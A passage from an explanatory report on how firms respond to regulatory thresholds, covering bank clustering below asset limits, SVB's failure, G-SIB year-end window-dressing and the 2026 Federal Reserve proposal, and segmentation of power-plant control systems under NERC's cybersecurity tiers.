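| $250 billion | Redrawn duties | Slightly stronger | 2 banks before, 4 after |

Banks clustered at around $90 billion, well short of the $100 billion threshold. They may have been leaving a margin in case of a sudden inflow of deposits.

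Siedlarek and Wang attribute the weaker effect at $250 billion to the fact that crossing that threshold mostly tightens existing duties, for instance by making stress tests annual. A bank that crosses $100 billion takes on new duties, including a Federal Reserve stress test every two years and liquidity requirements. At $250 billion a bank also becomes subject to an extra capital buffer, but US regulators have never activated it.

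A simpler reason may be that the $250 billion line was not really new. Under Dodd-Frank, stricter capital and liquidity rules already applied to banks of that size, so banks had a reason to stay below it before 2019 too. Almost three quarters of the nearby observations were already below the line in the earlier period. The researchers attribute this to there always being fewer banks at larger sizes, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

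The crossings are harder to interpret. The rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled after that threshold stopped triggering duties, and Siedlarek and Wang credit the change in rules. They are more careful about the higher thresholds, where a difference of one or two banks could be noise. They also note that pandemic relief payments greatly increased bank deposits and that inflation raised dollar values generally. Both would have pushed banks past $50 billion as well, so the rule change probably explains only part of the doubling. At $700 billion there were too few banks to study.

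### How much does the clustering matter?

Siedlarek and Wang treat clustering as an expected side effect of graded rules, not a sign of failure. If regulators tighten rules in steps as banks get bigger, some banks near each step will find it costly to cross and will hold back. Clustering also did not stop growth, since banks kept crossing both higher thresholds about as often as before.

The wider economic cost also looks small. In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the Dodd-Frank thresholds lowered total bank lending by about 0.07% and the output of firms that depend on bank loans by about 0.02%. The biggest banks' share of assets rose very slightly, because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer new banks opened. The model does not include lenders outside the banking system, which could replace some of the lost lending but could also add risk of their own.

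Some regulators might welcome pressure on banks to stay small. Morgan and Yang cite a speech in which Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, suggested treating capital requirements that rise with size as a progressive tax on being big. If a large bank's failure harms the whole economy, discouraging size is part of the purpose. This argument is reasonable at $250 billion but much weaker at $10 billion, because a bank of that size is not generally considered a danger to the financial system and the duties there mostly concern consumers and card fees.

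The size of the clustering effect also gives a rough check on whether the public gains when a bank holds back. In Kaplow's model, described earlier, a firm that shrinks to escape regulation reduces total harm only if the fall in its size outweighs the loss of the safeguards. At the $10 billion threshold, the bank that shrinks most comes down from $11 billion, a fall of about 9%. If harm is proportional to size, the public gains from this only if the rules would have cut harm per dollar of assets by less than 9%. At the $50 billion threshold, the largest fall is under 5%.

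So if the rules do much good, the public is worse off when a bank stays just below the threshold than when it crosses. The loss is limited mainly because few banks do this and most wait only a year or two before crossing. How much good the rules do is harder to judge, but one large failure gives some evidence.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was not an example of clustering. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, passing $100 billion on the way. When it failed in March 2023, it had about $212 billion in assets, which was below the $250 billion line, so the lighter rules of 2019 applied to it.

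SVB had taken in large deposits, mostly above the deposit insurance limit, and put the money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

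The Federal Reserve published its own review the same spring. It blamed the bank's directors and managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and act on them. It also blamed the changes of 2018 and 2019 for lowering standards and encouraging less assertive supervision. To test the effect of the lighter rules, staff worked out what the older ones would have required of the bank.

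| Requirement | Rules in force for SVB, March 2023 | Older rules | How SVB would have fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stressed withdrawals | None yet; a 70% version was due in late 2023 | Full version | Failed: 91% of the requirement in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Stable funding over one year | None yet; a 70% version was due in late 2023 | Full version | Passed |
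| Counting unrealised losses on some securities against capital | Optional | Required | Main capital ratio of 10.4% instead of 12.1% |
| Stress test run by the Federal Reserve | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 | Unknown |
| Stress test run by the bank | None after 2018 | Twice a year | Unknown |

Under the full requirement in the older rules, SVB would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December 2022 and about $14 billion more in February 2023. It would have narrowly passed the lighter 70% version, scoring about 102% against a pass mark of 100%.

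Neither shortfall is large beside withdrawals of $40 billion in a day. The figures imply that the full requirement was roughly $80 billion to $90 billion in liquid assets. That would have covered the first day's withdrawals, but not the further $100 billion or more that managers expected on the second. The Federal Reserve argued that the rules would have worked earlier, by drawing attention to the bank's position and pushing it to hold more liquid assets or raise capital sooner. Its overall judgement, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), was that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. (EGRRCPA is the 2018 law.)

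The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the liquidity rules were not necessarily designed to catch problems like SVB's, and that they treated some of its troublesome assets and deposits relatively favourably. Six months after the failure, the Federal Reserve's independent inspector general published *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which emphasised concentrated customers, uninsured deposits and managers who pursued growth without adequate controls. It also faulted the supervisors, whose approach "did not evolve with SVB's growth and increased complexity", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed Watchdog Faults Central Bank Officials on Oversight of SVB* (2023).

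The law firm Davis Polk compared the two reviews and noted that the inspector general blamed the lighter rules for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's review had singled out the same period. In July 2018 officials had raised the threshold for their more intensive supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, and the review estimated that this delayed closer scrutiny of SVB by at least three years. About 8 people supervised the bank before it crossed $100 billion, and the team that took over in 2021 had 20.

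Long transition periods made the delay worse. They work badly for a firm that triples in size within two years, as SVB did. SVB met the criteria for the new category in June 2021, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. Examiners also started from the satisfactory ratings SVB had earned as a smaller bank, which made it harder to downgrade the bank quickly.

Under the older rules, the full liquidity requirement applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB's assets were below the first threshold, but its foreign exposure passed the second in the second quarter of 2020, which would have placed it in the stricter class. The review cautions that SVB might have managed its size and foreign exposure to stay out of that class if the older rules had remained in force. Nobody can say whether it would have, but an estimate that applies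 those rules to the bank's actual balance sheet assumes that it would not.

The Federal Reserve is preparing to raise its size thresholds again. Holloway (2026), in *Fed weighs raising bank oversight thresholds, Reuters reports*, described draft plans in September, and Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported in October that banks will have to be bigger before tougher standards begin. Officials are also considering a five-year adjustment of fixed-dollar thresholds, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. If banks respond as they did after 2019, fewer will cluster just below the old thresholds and more will cluster just below the new ones. Like SVB after 2018, banks between an old threshold and its replacement will get lighter supervision without having to shrink.

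## Can a bank shrink only for the day it is measured?

A bank that wants to stay under $10 billion in assets has to give up growth for as long as it stays there. The world's largest banks can stay below some of their thresholds more easily, because regulators set their extra capital requirement once a year, largely from their balance sheets on the last day of the financial year. A bank can cut some of its business in late December and rebuild it in January, which regulators call window-dressing. There is good evidence that the thresholds cause banks to do this with derivatives, and weaker evidence for short-term secured loans.

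### How regulators score the largest banks

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure could threaten the world's financial system. The official November 2023 list named 29. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree on international standards, designed the method for identifying these banks and setting the extra capital each must hold. The method uses 13 indicators, one more than the US version.

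| Category (20% each) | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims, 10%; liabilities, 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, 6.67%; debts to them, 6.67%; securities the bank has issued, 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody, 6.67%; payments, 6.67%; underwriting, 3.33%; trading volume, 3.33% |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, 6.67%; assets that are hard to value, 6.67%; trading and available-for-sale securities, 6.67% |

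For each indicator, the committee works out a bank's share of the total for a sample of about 75 large banks, which stands in for the whole industry. It multiplies each share by the indicator's weight, adds up the results and expresses the sum in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent:

score = 10,000 × sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ total for all banks)

A bank with 3% of the total on every indicator would score 300. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB, and its score determines which of five buckets it falls into.

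| Score | Capital surcharge (% of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0 |
| 230–329 | 1.5 |
| 330–429 | 2.0 |
| 430–529 | 2.5 |
| 530–629 | 3.5 |

Risk-weighted assets are a total in which riskier loans count for more. The bank has to meet the surcharge with shareholders' money. If its score rises from 229 to 230, it needs extra capital equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, so the requirement jumps at each bucket line. Supervisors can overrule the score, but under the framework they are meant to do so rarely.

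Payments and underwriting are totals for the whole year, which a bank can't change much in the last week. Most of the other indicators are amounts outstanding on a single day.

### A December cut, worked through

Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree directly, without an exchange. The indicator counts their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments, which is far larger than the money at risk. The worldwide notional total was about €632 trillion in mid-2022.

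Suppose a bank holds €48 trillion of these contracts, about as much as the largest holder in the data used in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024). Its 7.6% share, weighted at 6.67%, gives it about 51 points. If its other indicators bring its score to 236, it belongs in the second bucket, with a surcharge of 1.5%. In December it cuts its derivatives by a fifth, to €38.4 trillion. This lowers its score by about 10 points, to 226, and its surcharge drops to 1.0%. If the bank has €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it needs €5 billion less capital for at least a year, though the cut in derivatives need only last a few days.

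Most banks would gain less. Banks that usually sit just below a bucket line hold about €19 trillion on average, and cutting that by a fifth saves only 4 points. To get below a line, such a bank must already be very close to it or cut other things as well.

Because the score is relative, one bank's cut raises the other banks' shares. If every bank cut its derivatives by a fifth, all the shares would stay the same. If every bank except the one in the example did so, that bank's derivatives would score 62 points instead of 51. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, point out that a bank may therefore window-dress just to stop its score from rising.

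### Do the bucket lines cause the cuts?

Derivatives holdings shrink at year-end partly because clients trade less over the holidays and other rules and levies also use year-end figures. To isolate the effect of the surcharge, Naylor and colleagues used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks hold about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The data run from 2010 to 2022, so they begin well before regulators started to phase in the surcharge in 2016.

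The researchers then sorted the banks by their distance from a bucket line. Fifteen usually scored no more than 40 points below a line, so they had the most to gain from a small cut. The other 55 were above a line or far from one. Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end, on the researchers' measure. Afterwards, the 55 kept making cuts of about the same size, while the 15 made larger cuts, which passed 20% in 2019.

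After allowing for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimated that the surcharge caused the 15 banks to cut their derivatives by an extra 8 percentage points. The banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so the extra cut was about €28 trillion, which the researchers round to €30 trillion. That is about 5% of the world total and about half of the observed year-end fall.

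This comparison is persuasive because the effects of holidays and other rules should not depend on how close a bank is to a bucket line. Any other cause would have to affect mainly the banks just below a line and begin at about the same time as the surcharge. The 55 other banks did not reduce their cuts after 2016, so they don't seem to have taken on the business.

The result depends on how the researchers define "just below". They chose the 40-point range after looking at a plot of the same data. When they widened the group to include banks up to 15 or 25 points above a line, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Leaving those banks out is reasonable, since a bank just above a line may expect supervisors to put it back in the higher bucket if it dips below. The yearly estimates are clear only for 2017 to 2019. By 2021, seven banks were just below a line, down from 16 in 2017.

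The euro figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The published formula adds the fall since the third quarter to the rebound in the following first quarter, then divides by the average of those two quarters. Holdings that go from 100 to 90 and back to 100 count as a 20% cut. Taken literally, the formula counts the cut twice, and correcting for that would halve the €30 trillion. Alternative measures that count the fall only once gave effects of 6 to 8 points, or roughly €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The estimate of "about half" is safer, because both sides of that comparison use the same formula.

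### Weaker evidence for repos

A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. Most last a single day, so a bank can cut them quickly, and they count towards several indicators.

Naylor and colleagues estimated that banks just below a line cut repos by an extra 13 percentage points after 2016, but the estimate is only marginally significant, and it is not significant when they leave out the smaller banks. In the raw data, banks far from a line cut repos more than those just below one. The researchers suspect that quarterly figures are too coarse for a market that changes daily.

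Daily data show the pattern more clearly. According to Torstensson and Welz, European banks start reducing repos six or seven days before year-end, cut volumes by about 25%, and take more than ten days to return to normal. A 2023 study by Bassi and colleagues found that G-SIBs near a bucket line cut the repos that would appear on their year-end balance sheets and kept those that would not, while G-SIBs further away kept both. This pattern is consistent with window-dressing, but the study covered only six G-SIBs, three in each group.

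### Did any bank end up with too little capital?

Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik compared the year-end scores of EU banks with estimates for the neighbouring quarters. They estimated that the year-end fall in scores lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these banks avoided G-SIB designation altogether, according to Naylor and colleagues.

These are estimates because regulators don't collect the full set of global data between year-ends. Torstensson and Welz faced the same problem when they studied 18 European banks. They found that official scores for the eight G-SIBs were on average 7 points lower than scores based on the first three quarters, with gaps of up to 38 points. However, they had to use year-end figures for banks outside their sample. If those banks also cut back in December, the true world total was higher during the year and the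 estimated gaps are too large.

Buckets are 100 points wide, so if scores were spread evenly, a 7-point drop would move about one G-SIB in 14 into a lower bucket each year. Window-dressing therefore makes little difference to most banks, but the few that move down a bucket hold less capital than their activity during the rest of the year would require.

### The industry's objection

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the eight US G-SIBs, disputes that its members window-dress. It compared their third- and fourth-quarter scores from 2018 to 2023 with those of 29 other US banks, which are far too small to become G-SIBs and so have no reason to manage their scores. In both groups some scores rose at year-end and others fell, and the Forum saw no "smoking gun". It suggested that tax planning, accounting and contract renewals could explain the falls.

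This comparison would probably miss window-dressing even if it were happening. It pools all eight G-SIBs regardless of how close each is to a bucket threshold, though a bank in the middle of a bucket gains nothing from a small cut. All the data come from after 2016, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. It also uses total scores, and in the worked example a 20% cut in derivatives lowered the total score by only 4%, which ordinary changes in other indicators could easily hide.

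The seasonal argument is stronger. Banks cut derivatives at year-end before the surcharge existed, and the surcharge doesn't explain about half of the later fall. Torstensson and Welz also found that European G-SIBs and other banks reduced their scores by similar percentages. But seasonal demand can't easily explain why banks just below a line began to cut more than the others after 2016.

Naylor and colleagues found sharp year-end falls in banks' derivatives. Their sample included US banks, but they did not publish a separate US estimate. The striking falls in repos were in the euro area. One likely reason is the leverage ratio, a separate rule that limits borrowing relative to total assets. EU banks can calculate it from quarter-end figures, while regulators in some other places require daily averages. A US study by the Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende found that G-SIBs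 cut derivatives more at year-end than other banks did. But the US has only eight G-SIBs, so researchers are unlikely to get a conclusive answer from US data alone.

The Forum is right that a bank's intentions can't be inferred from these data, but regulators may not need to know them. If a bank's December figures understate its activity for the rest of the year, its surcharge is too low, whether the bank planned the drop or its clients did less business over the holidays.

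### What the Federal Reserve proposed in 2026

US G-SIBs calculate two scores and are subject to the higher of the two surcharges. Method 1 closely follows Basel. Method 2, which usually gives the higher surcharge, replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, and multiplies the dollar amounts in the other categories by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with world totals. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed changes to the calculation and withdrew a 2023 proposal. The Board noted that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a bucket, especially at year-end.

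The proposal would replace the snapshot with averages for nine indicators. G-SIBs would report daily averages for the four that are easiest to adjust, including derivatives, and monthly averages for the other five. The worked example shows how much the choice of average affects a bank.

| How the bank reports its derivatives | Weight of a December cut | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on 31 December | All | 10 |
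| Average of four quarter-ends | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 1/12 | 0.8 |
| Average of every business day, with a ten-day cut | About 1/25 | 0.4 |

Experience with the leverage ratio suggests that banks shrink less for the measurement day when they must report averages. Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren found that EU banks, which could use quarter-end figures, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-ends much more than banks that had to use daily averages.

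The second change would make the surcharge increase at each threshold smaller. Method 2 buckets would be 20 points wide instead of 100, and each would add 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge instead of 0.5. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would need $1 billion more capital when it crossed a threshold, rather than $5 billion. The surcharge would rise by 0.2 percentage points for a bank at the very top of an old bucket and fall by 0.2 percentage points for one at the very bottom.

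Smaller steps do not by themselves reduce the overall reward for window-dressing. If scores are spread evenly, a 10-point cut now helps one bank in ten and saves it 0.5 percentage points. Under the new scale, the same cut would help one bank in two and save it 0.1 percentage points, so the average saving across all banks would not change. Averaging measurements over time would remove most of the gain, and smaller steps would reduce the effect of any remaining error in a bank's score.

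The third change is indexation, the automatic adjustment of a threshold for growth or inflation. The method 2 coefficients have stayed the same since 2015, so a bank that only grows with the economy gets a higher score. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve would divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then lower them every year as the US economy grows in dollar terms. It would not raise them in a downturn, because that would increase capital requirements at a bad time.

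Banks that are not G-SIBs would use an average of four quarter-ends, on the grounds that they have less reason to manage their figures. Torstensson and Welz had warned that different reporting rules for different classes of bank could create a new cliff just below G-SIB status. The concern is fair in Europe, where some banks are close to the threshold, but less so in the United States if the Forum is right that no other US bank is near it.

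### Comments and current status

In a joint letter in June, the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026) welcomed the indexation but wanted the first adjustment to be 1.91 instead of 1.2, to match the growth of the US economy, in dollar terms, from the end of 2012 to the end of 2025. Dividing by 1.2 lowers the affected parts of a score by about 17%, while dividing by 1.91 lowers them by about 48%. The two groups also asked the Board to require averages of derivatives no more often than monthly. Monthly averages would still remove most of the gain from a single December cut, but a bank could reduce its score further by cutting at every month-end. The Board's answer on cost is that G-SIBs already keep daily derivatives data for other purposes.

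The proposal would measure a bank's short-term funding by its amount instead of its ratio to risk-weighted assets. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it, according to Volkova's *Clash of titans* (2026). The current ratio gives a bank with more risk-weighted assets a lower score for the same amount of funding, so the change would shift part of the burden towards such banks.

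On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Board expected to finalise the surcharge rule shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes. The next day Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported that six US banks faced higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under Basel's, and that the reforms could narrow the gap.

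The Basel Committee opened its own consultation on window-dressing in March 2024 and had not finished it by June 2026. That month, the two industry groups asked the Federal Reserve not to change method 1 reporting until the Committee had finished. The US changes would take effect two calendar quarters after the Board adopts them, so even if it adopts them in 2026, US banks will still report most of these indicators as a snapshot for 31 December 2026.

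## What happens at the edge of the electricity cybersecurity tiers?

Power plant owners can rebuild the computers that run their turbines to get below a cybersecurity threshold, though they can't take out a turbine for a reporting date the way a bank can cut its derivatives for a few days in December. US grid rules rate each control system by how much generating capacity it could disrupt, so a very large plant with divided controls may have no system in the medium tier. Many owners have divided their controls, and this probably makes a catastrophic loss less likely as long as the parts are truly separate. The bigger weakness is among the smaller sites below the threshold, because an attacker could disrupt many of them at once.

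### Why fixed criteria replaced owners' own assessments

NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, sorts control systems under a standard called CIP-002. Under the first three versions, each owner designed its own risk assessment and used it to list its "critical assets" and the computers those assets depended on. The cybersecurity standards applied in full to the listed computers and not at all to the rest, so each owner had a large say in how much regulation it faced.

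FERC, the federal commission that approves NERC's standards, found that the owners' methods generally did not identify critical assets adequately. In *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), it approved 17 fixed criteria that every owner had to apply. Under these criteria, the number of control centres rated critical would rise from 425 to 553, about 74% of the total. The grid had not changed, so the increase came from replacing the owners' judgement with a common test.

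Two utilities opposed the change. Hydro-Québec said the criteria selected equipment by its voltage or megawatts, regardless of whether the grid depended on it, and wanted owners' assessments to continue alongside them. NV Energy said the criteria would rate its 500-kilovolt lines critical even though the grid could operate reliably without them, because the lines are radial (they run out to one place instead of linking parts of the grid). FERC answered that NERC had given a technical basis for its numbers and that the criteria would protect more of the equipment that clearly needed it. That is a good reason to adopt the criteria, but it doesn't show that NV Energy was wrong about its own lines.

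Under Version 4, anything off the list still had no duties. Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, put every control system on the bulk grid into a high, medium or low tier, with some minimum duties even in the lowest. According to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), the standards then covered millions of devices, up from a much smaller number of critical ones. FERC approved the latest version of the criteria, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, in March 2026.

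| Tier | Control systems it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those at the largest control centres | A centre that balances supply and demand for at least 3,000 MW of generation |
| Medium | Those at smaller control centres, the largest plants and major substations | A shared system that can affect 1,500 MW at one plant |
| Low | All others on the bulk grid | A system that runs one 20 MW generator |

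The rating applies to each control system rather than to the whole site. A substation may have one device that protects a 500-kilovolt line and another that protects a 100-kilovolt line, and only the first is medium-impact.

### The 1,500 MW test, step by step

To decide whether a power plant has any medium-impact systems under the main criterion for generation, its owner works through five steps:

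1. Group the generating units that stand at a single plant location.
2. Add up their highest net capacity over the preceding 12 calendar months, counting only units that feed the same interconnection (one of the separately synchronised grids that make up the North American network). If the total is below 1,500 MW, the criterion does not apply.
3. Identify the control systems that units share.
4. Keep those that could disrupt the reliable operation of units within 15 minutes.
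5. For each remaining system, add up the capacity of all the units it could disrupt. If the total is 1,500 MW or more, the system is medium-impact.

Hydro-Québec asked FERC what counts as a group of units, and whether the units had to share a transformer. FERC said the transformer was irrelevant, so an owner can't avoid the criterion by putting units on different transformers. A single plant location is a defined physical area, often with one fence, one entrance, one management, and shared facilities such as cooling water.

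Using the highest capacity of the past year also prevents the kind of window-dressing seen at banks. If an owner lowers a plant's rating for a month, the old figure still counts for the rest of the year.

The 15-minute test limits the criterion to systems with an immediate effect on the grid. NERC gave the example of a computer that controls a plant's coal supply. The plant needs the computer, but may not lose output within 15 minutes if it fails, presumably because the plant already has coal on hand. Hydro-Québec found it unclear how an owner should judge whether operation was still reliable after 15 minutes, and FERC referred the company to NERC for advice. NERC's definition of a covered device uses the same 15-minute limit, so a system that can't affect any grid equipment within that time is outside all three tiers.

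The 1,500 MW figure comes from contingency reserves, the spare capacity that grid operators keep ready to replace a sudden loss. A larger loss could exceed what an operator has available. NERC has described the figure inconsistently. In its 2011 petition, it said the number came from the most significant reserves held in the various regions, but in its 2022 review it called 1,500 MW an average. If it is an average, some operators hold less, and losing a plant below the line could exhaust their reserves.

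According to Alrich (2018), *Are Generating Plants Vulnerable to a Cyber attack?*, the drafters approved a higher figure of 2,200 MW at a meeting in the summer of 2010 but lowered it before they finished. NERC estimated that the 1,500 MW line would cover about 146 generators in the United States, with 29% of the country's installed capacity.

### Four units under one control system, then two

A hypothetical plant has four 500 MW units on one site, feeding one grid, and a single control system runs all four. An attacker who took over that system could stop 2,000 MW within minutes, so it is medium-impact. The owner then replaces it with two separate systems that run two units each. Neither can affect more than 1,000 MW, so both are low-impact, although the plant can still produce 2,000 MW.

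Segmentation means dividing a plant's control systems so that no single one can affect enough capacity to reach a threshold. The result depends on exactly how the owner divides them.

| Layout | Most capacity one system can affect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One system runs all four units | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| Two systems run two units each | 1,000 MW | Both low |
| One system runs three units and another runs one | 1,500 MW | Larger system medium, smaller one low |
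| Two systems run two units each, but all four units need one cooling-water system to keep running | 2,000 MW | Cooling-water system medium, the other two low |

In the third layout, the larger system is exactly at the threshold and counts as medium-impact. If each unit produced 499 MW, the same system would affect 1,497 MW and be low-impact. In the fourth, the owner has rebuilt the main controls but still has a medium-impact system, because the cooling water could stop every unit within 15 minutes.

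The criterion counts the capacity of the units a system could disrupt, not the output that would be lost. Under NERC's wording, a system that could only make all four units run unreliably would presumably still count as affecting 2,000 MW.

Segmentation also leaves part of the site in the higher tiers. Alrich points out that the switchyard connecting the plant to the grid remains medium-impact, and that the control centre that dispatches the plant must still count the plant's full capacity. Under CIP-002-8, a generating company's control centre is in the high tier if it runs a plant that meets the 1,500 MW criterion.

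### Is segmentation a loophole?

Critics call segmentation a loophole because a divided plant has the same turbines, output and neighbours as before, but its owner no longer has to meet the costlier medium standard. This gives the owner a financial reason to divide the plant even if security doesn't improve.

Alrich, a consultant who advises utilities on compliance, calls this view a popular misconception. He compares an 1,800 MW plant, made up of three separately controlled 600 MW units, to three 600 MW plants near each other. He argues that a cyberattack is no more likely to shut down all three units than all three plants, and that the only difference is that the units share a fence. The rules already treat the three plants as low-impact.

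NERC's 2022 review described a plant with two 800 MW units on one flat control network, meaning a network without internal barriers. A problem that would otherwise stop one unit could stop both, raising the potential loss from 800 MW to 1,600 MW. Many owners discovered such arrangements when they applied the criterion and decided to divide the systems. NERC considers this a benefit of the criterion, because separation limits how far a fault or an attack can spread.

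The argument for segmentation is a good one, but it depends on how likely an attacker is to get into both halves. Let p be the yearly chance of a successful attack on the undivided system under medium-tier protection, and q the chance of one on each divided system under lighter, low-tier protection. Let c be the chance that, once one half has fallen, the other falls too. Dividing the plant makes the loss of all its capacity less likely only if

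q × c < p

Suppose p is 1% and q is 3% (both figures are invented). If attacks on the two halves are independent, c is also 3%, and the chance of losing all 2,000 MW falls from 1% to 0.09%. If the same stolen password opens the second system half the time, c is 50% and the chance rises from 1% to 1.5%. In this example, segmentation lowers the chance as long as c is below one in three.

If losses of the two halves are independent, the chance of losing at least one rises from 1% to about 6%. Grid operators can usually replace 1,000 MW from reserves, so more frequent small losses may be acceptable if large ones become rarer, though the plant's owner and its customers might disagree.

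Alrich's comparison can also support stricter rules. If one attacker could reach three neighbouring 600 MW plants through the same supplier or login, those plants may need more protection than the low tier gives them, whether or not they share a fence. He accepts that the case for a line nearer 500 MW is a different argument. He also doubts that losing any single plant would destabilise the wider grid, since operators plan for such losses. He considers a coordinated attack on several plants the real danger, though very hard to carry out.

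Segmentation therefore reduces the damage that one successful attack can do, whatever the owner's motive, provided the controls are properly separated. Moving chemicals to a rented yard next door, by contrast, leaves the same town exposed to the same stock. If an AI developer divided a model or a company to stay below a threshold, the effect on risk would likewise depend on whether the parts were really separate.

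### What counts as proof, and how many plants have done it

Under CIP-002-8, owners must have dated lists of their high- and medium-impact systems and of the sites that contain low-impact ones. They must review the lists at least every 15 months, have a senior manager approve them, and keep the evidence for three years. An owner that has divided its plant must therefore be ready to show why its medium-impact list is empty. According to Alrich, auditors look very closely when the owner of a plant above 1,500 MW claims to have no medium-impact systems there.

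Besides producing a network diagram, engineers have to trace cables and control logic to find anything that crosses between the two halves, such as vibration monitors, switchgear, fuel controls or the compressed air supply for instruments. Where they find a link, the owner has to reroute it or accept that the shared system is medium-impact. This work can be expensive and its extent is hard to predict, whereas the cost of complying with the medium tier is fairly well known. Segmentation is easiest to justify when the owner is replacing the controls anyway.

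The standard also treats wrong categorisation as a high-risk type of violation, but measures its severity mostly by the number of systems affected. If a company has 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems and rates up to five of them too low, the violation gets the lowest severity level, even if one of the misrated systems can stop 2,000 MW.

NERC says that "many" owners segmented their plants but gives no number, and the 2022 review does not report what security the plants had before or afterwards. The estimate of 146 generators is only a rough ceiling on the number of plants divided in the early years, when owners first applied the criterion.

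The method economists used to find clustering among banks would probably miss segmentation. A bank has to hold down its total assets to stay below a threshold, so the effect appears in the distribution of bank sizes. The owner of a 2,000 MW plant keeps all 2,000 MW and changes only how much of it each control system can reach. To see whether systems cluster just below 1,500 MW, researchers would need to know the capacity each one can reach, and NERC has not published those figures.

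### Other ways to stay below a line

An owner could also take a plant out of service. In 2012 MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, warned that owners might withdraw plants that planners identify as necessary for reliability, regardless of size, before the designation took effect. FERC disagreed, because owners could apply to recover compliance costs through their rates. It had already conditionally approved such cost recovery for blackstart plants, which can start without outside power and help restore the grid after a blackout. The 2012 criteria rated every blackstart plant in a restoration plan as critical, but the current standard puts them in the low tier.

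Planners can bring a plant below 1,500 MW into the medium tier, a power that works like residual designation. They identify these plants in studies that other reliability standards require, and the owner then applies the result. FERC stressed in 2012 that planners do not choose plants for cybersecurity purposes.

Planning law gives a clearer example of generators sized to fit a limit. In England, a solar farm of more than 50 MW used to need consent from the national government, usually a slower and more expensive process than applying to the local council. Many developers chose 49.9 MW. The government raised the limit for solar farms to 100 MW at the end of 2025.

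These limits determine who grants permission to build, whereas consequence-based tiers determine which safeguards a plant needs because of the harm its failure could cause. The 49.9 MW solar farms are evidence that developers will trim capacity when a small reduction avoids a slow procedure, and that this is easy before a site made up of thousands of panels is built. They provide little evidence about the 1,500 MW line, because the owner of an existing plant just above it could permanently lower the plant's rated output but would lose the income from those megawatts every year.

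### How risk collected in the low tier

The low tier holds most of the grid's control systems. NERC found that most low-impact generation is at sites of less than 500 MW, and that losing any one of them would generally have only local effects. The grid regularly withstands similar losses from lightning and mechanical failure.

An attacker can attack several sites at once, while lightning rarely hits more than one. Three plants of just under 500 MW each add up to slightly less than 1,500 MW, and four add up to nearly 2,000 MW. Four successful attacks on low-impact plants could therefore remove as much power as one attack on the undivided plant in the example. NERC calls this a coordinated attack.

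The concern grew after December 2020, when the security firm FireEye disclosed an attack on SolarWinds, whose network-management software is used by many organisations. In May 2020, NERC's board had adopted a 6,000-point threshold for transmission control centres, which would have clarified that centres below it were low-impact. The board withdrew the change in February 2021 and asked for a review of the low-impact criteria. CIP-002-8 later included the same 6,000-point threshold.

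The review team, made up of cybersecurity and compliance experts from across the industry, published its report in October 2022. It ranked methods of attacking many sites at once by their ease, likely effect and probability. Unauthorised remote access and malicious software ranked highest, ahead of attacks through suppliers and attacks by insiders with physical access.

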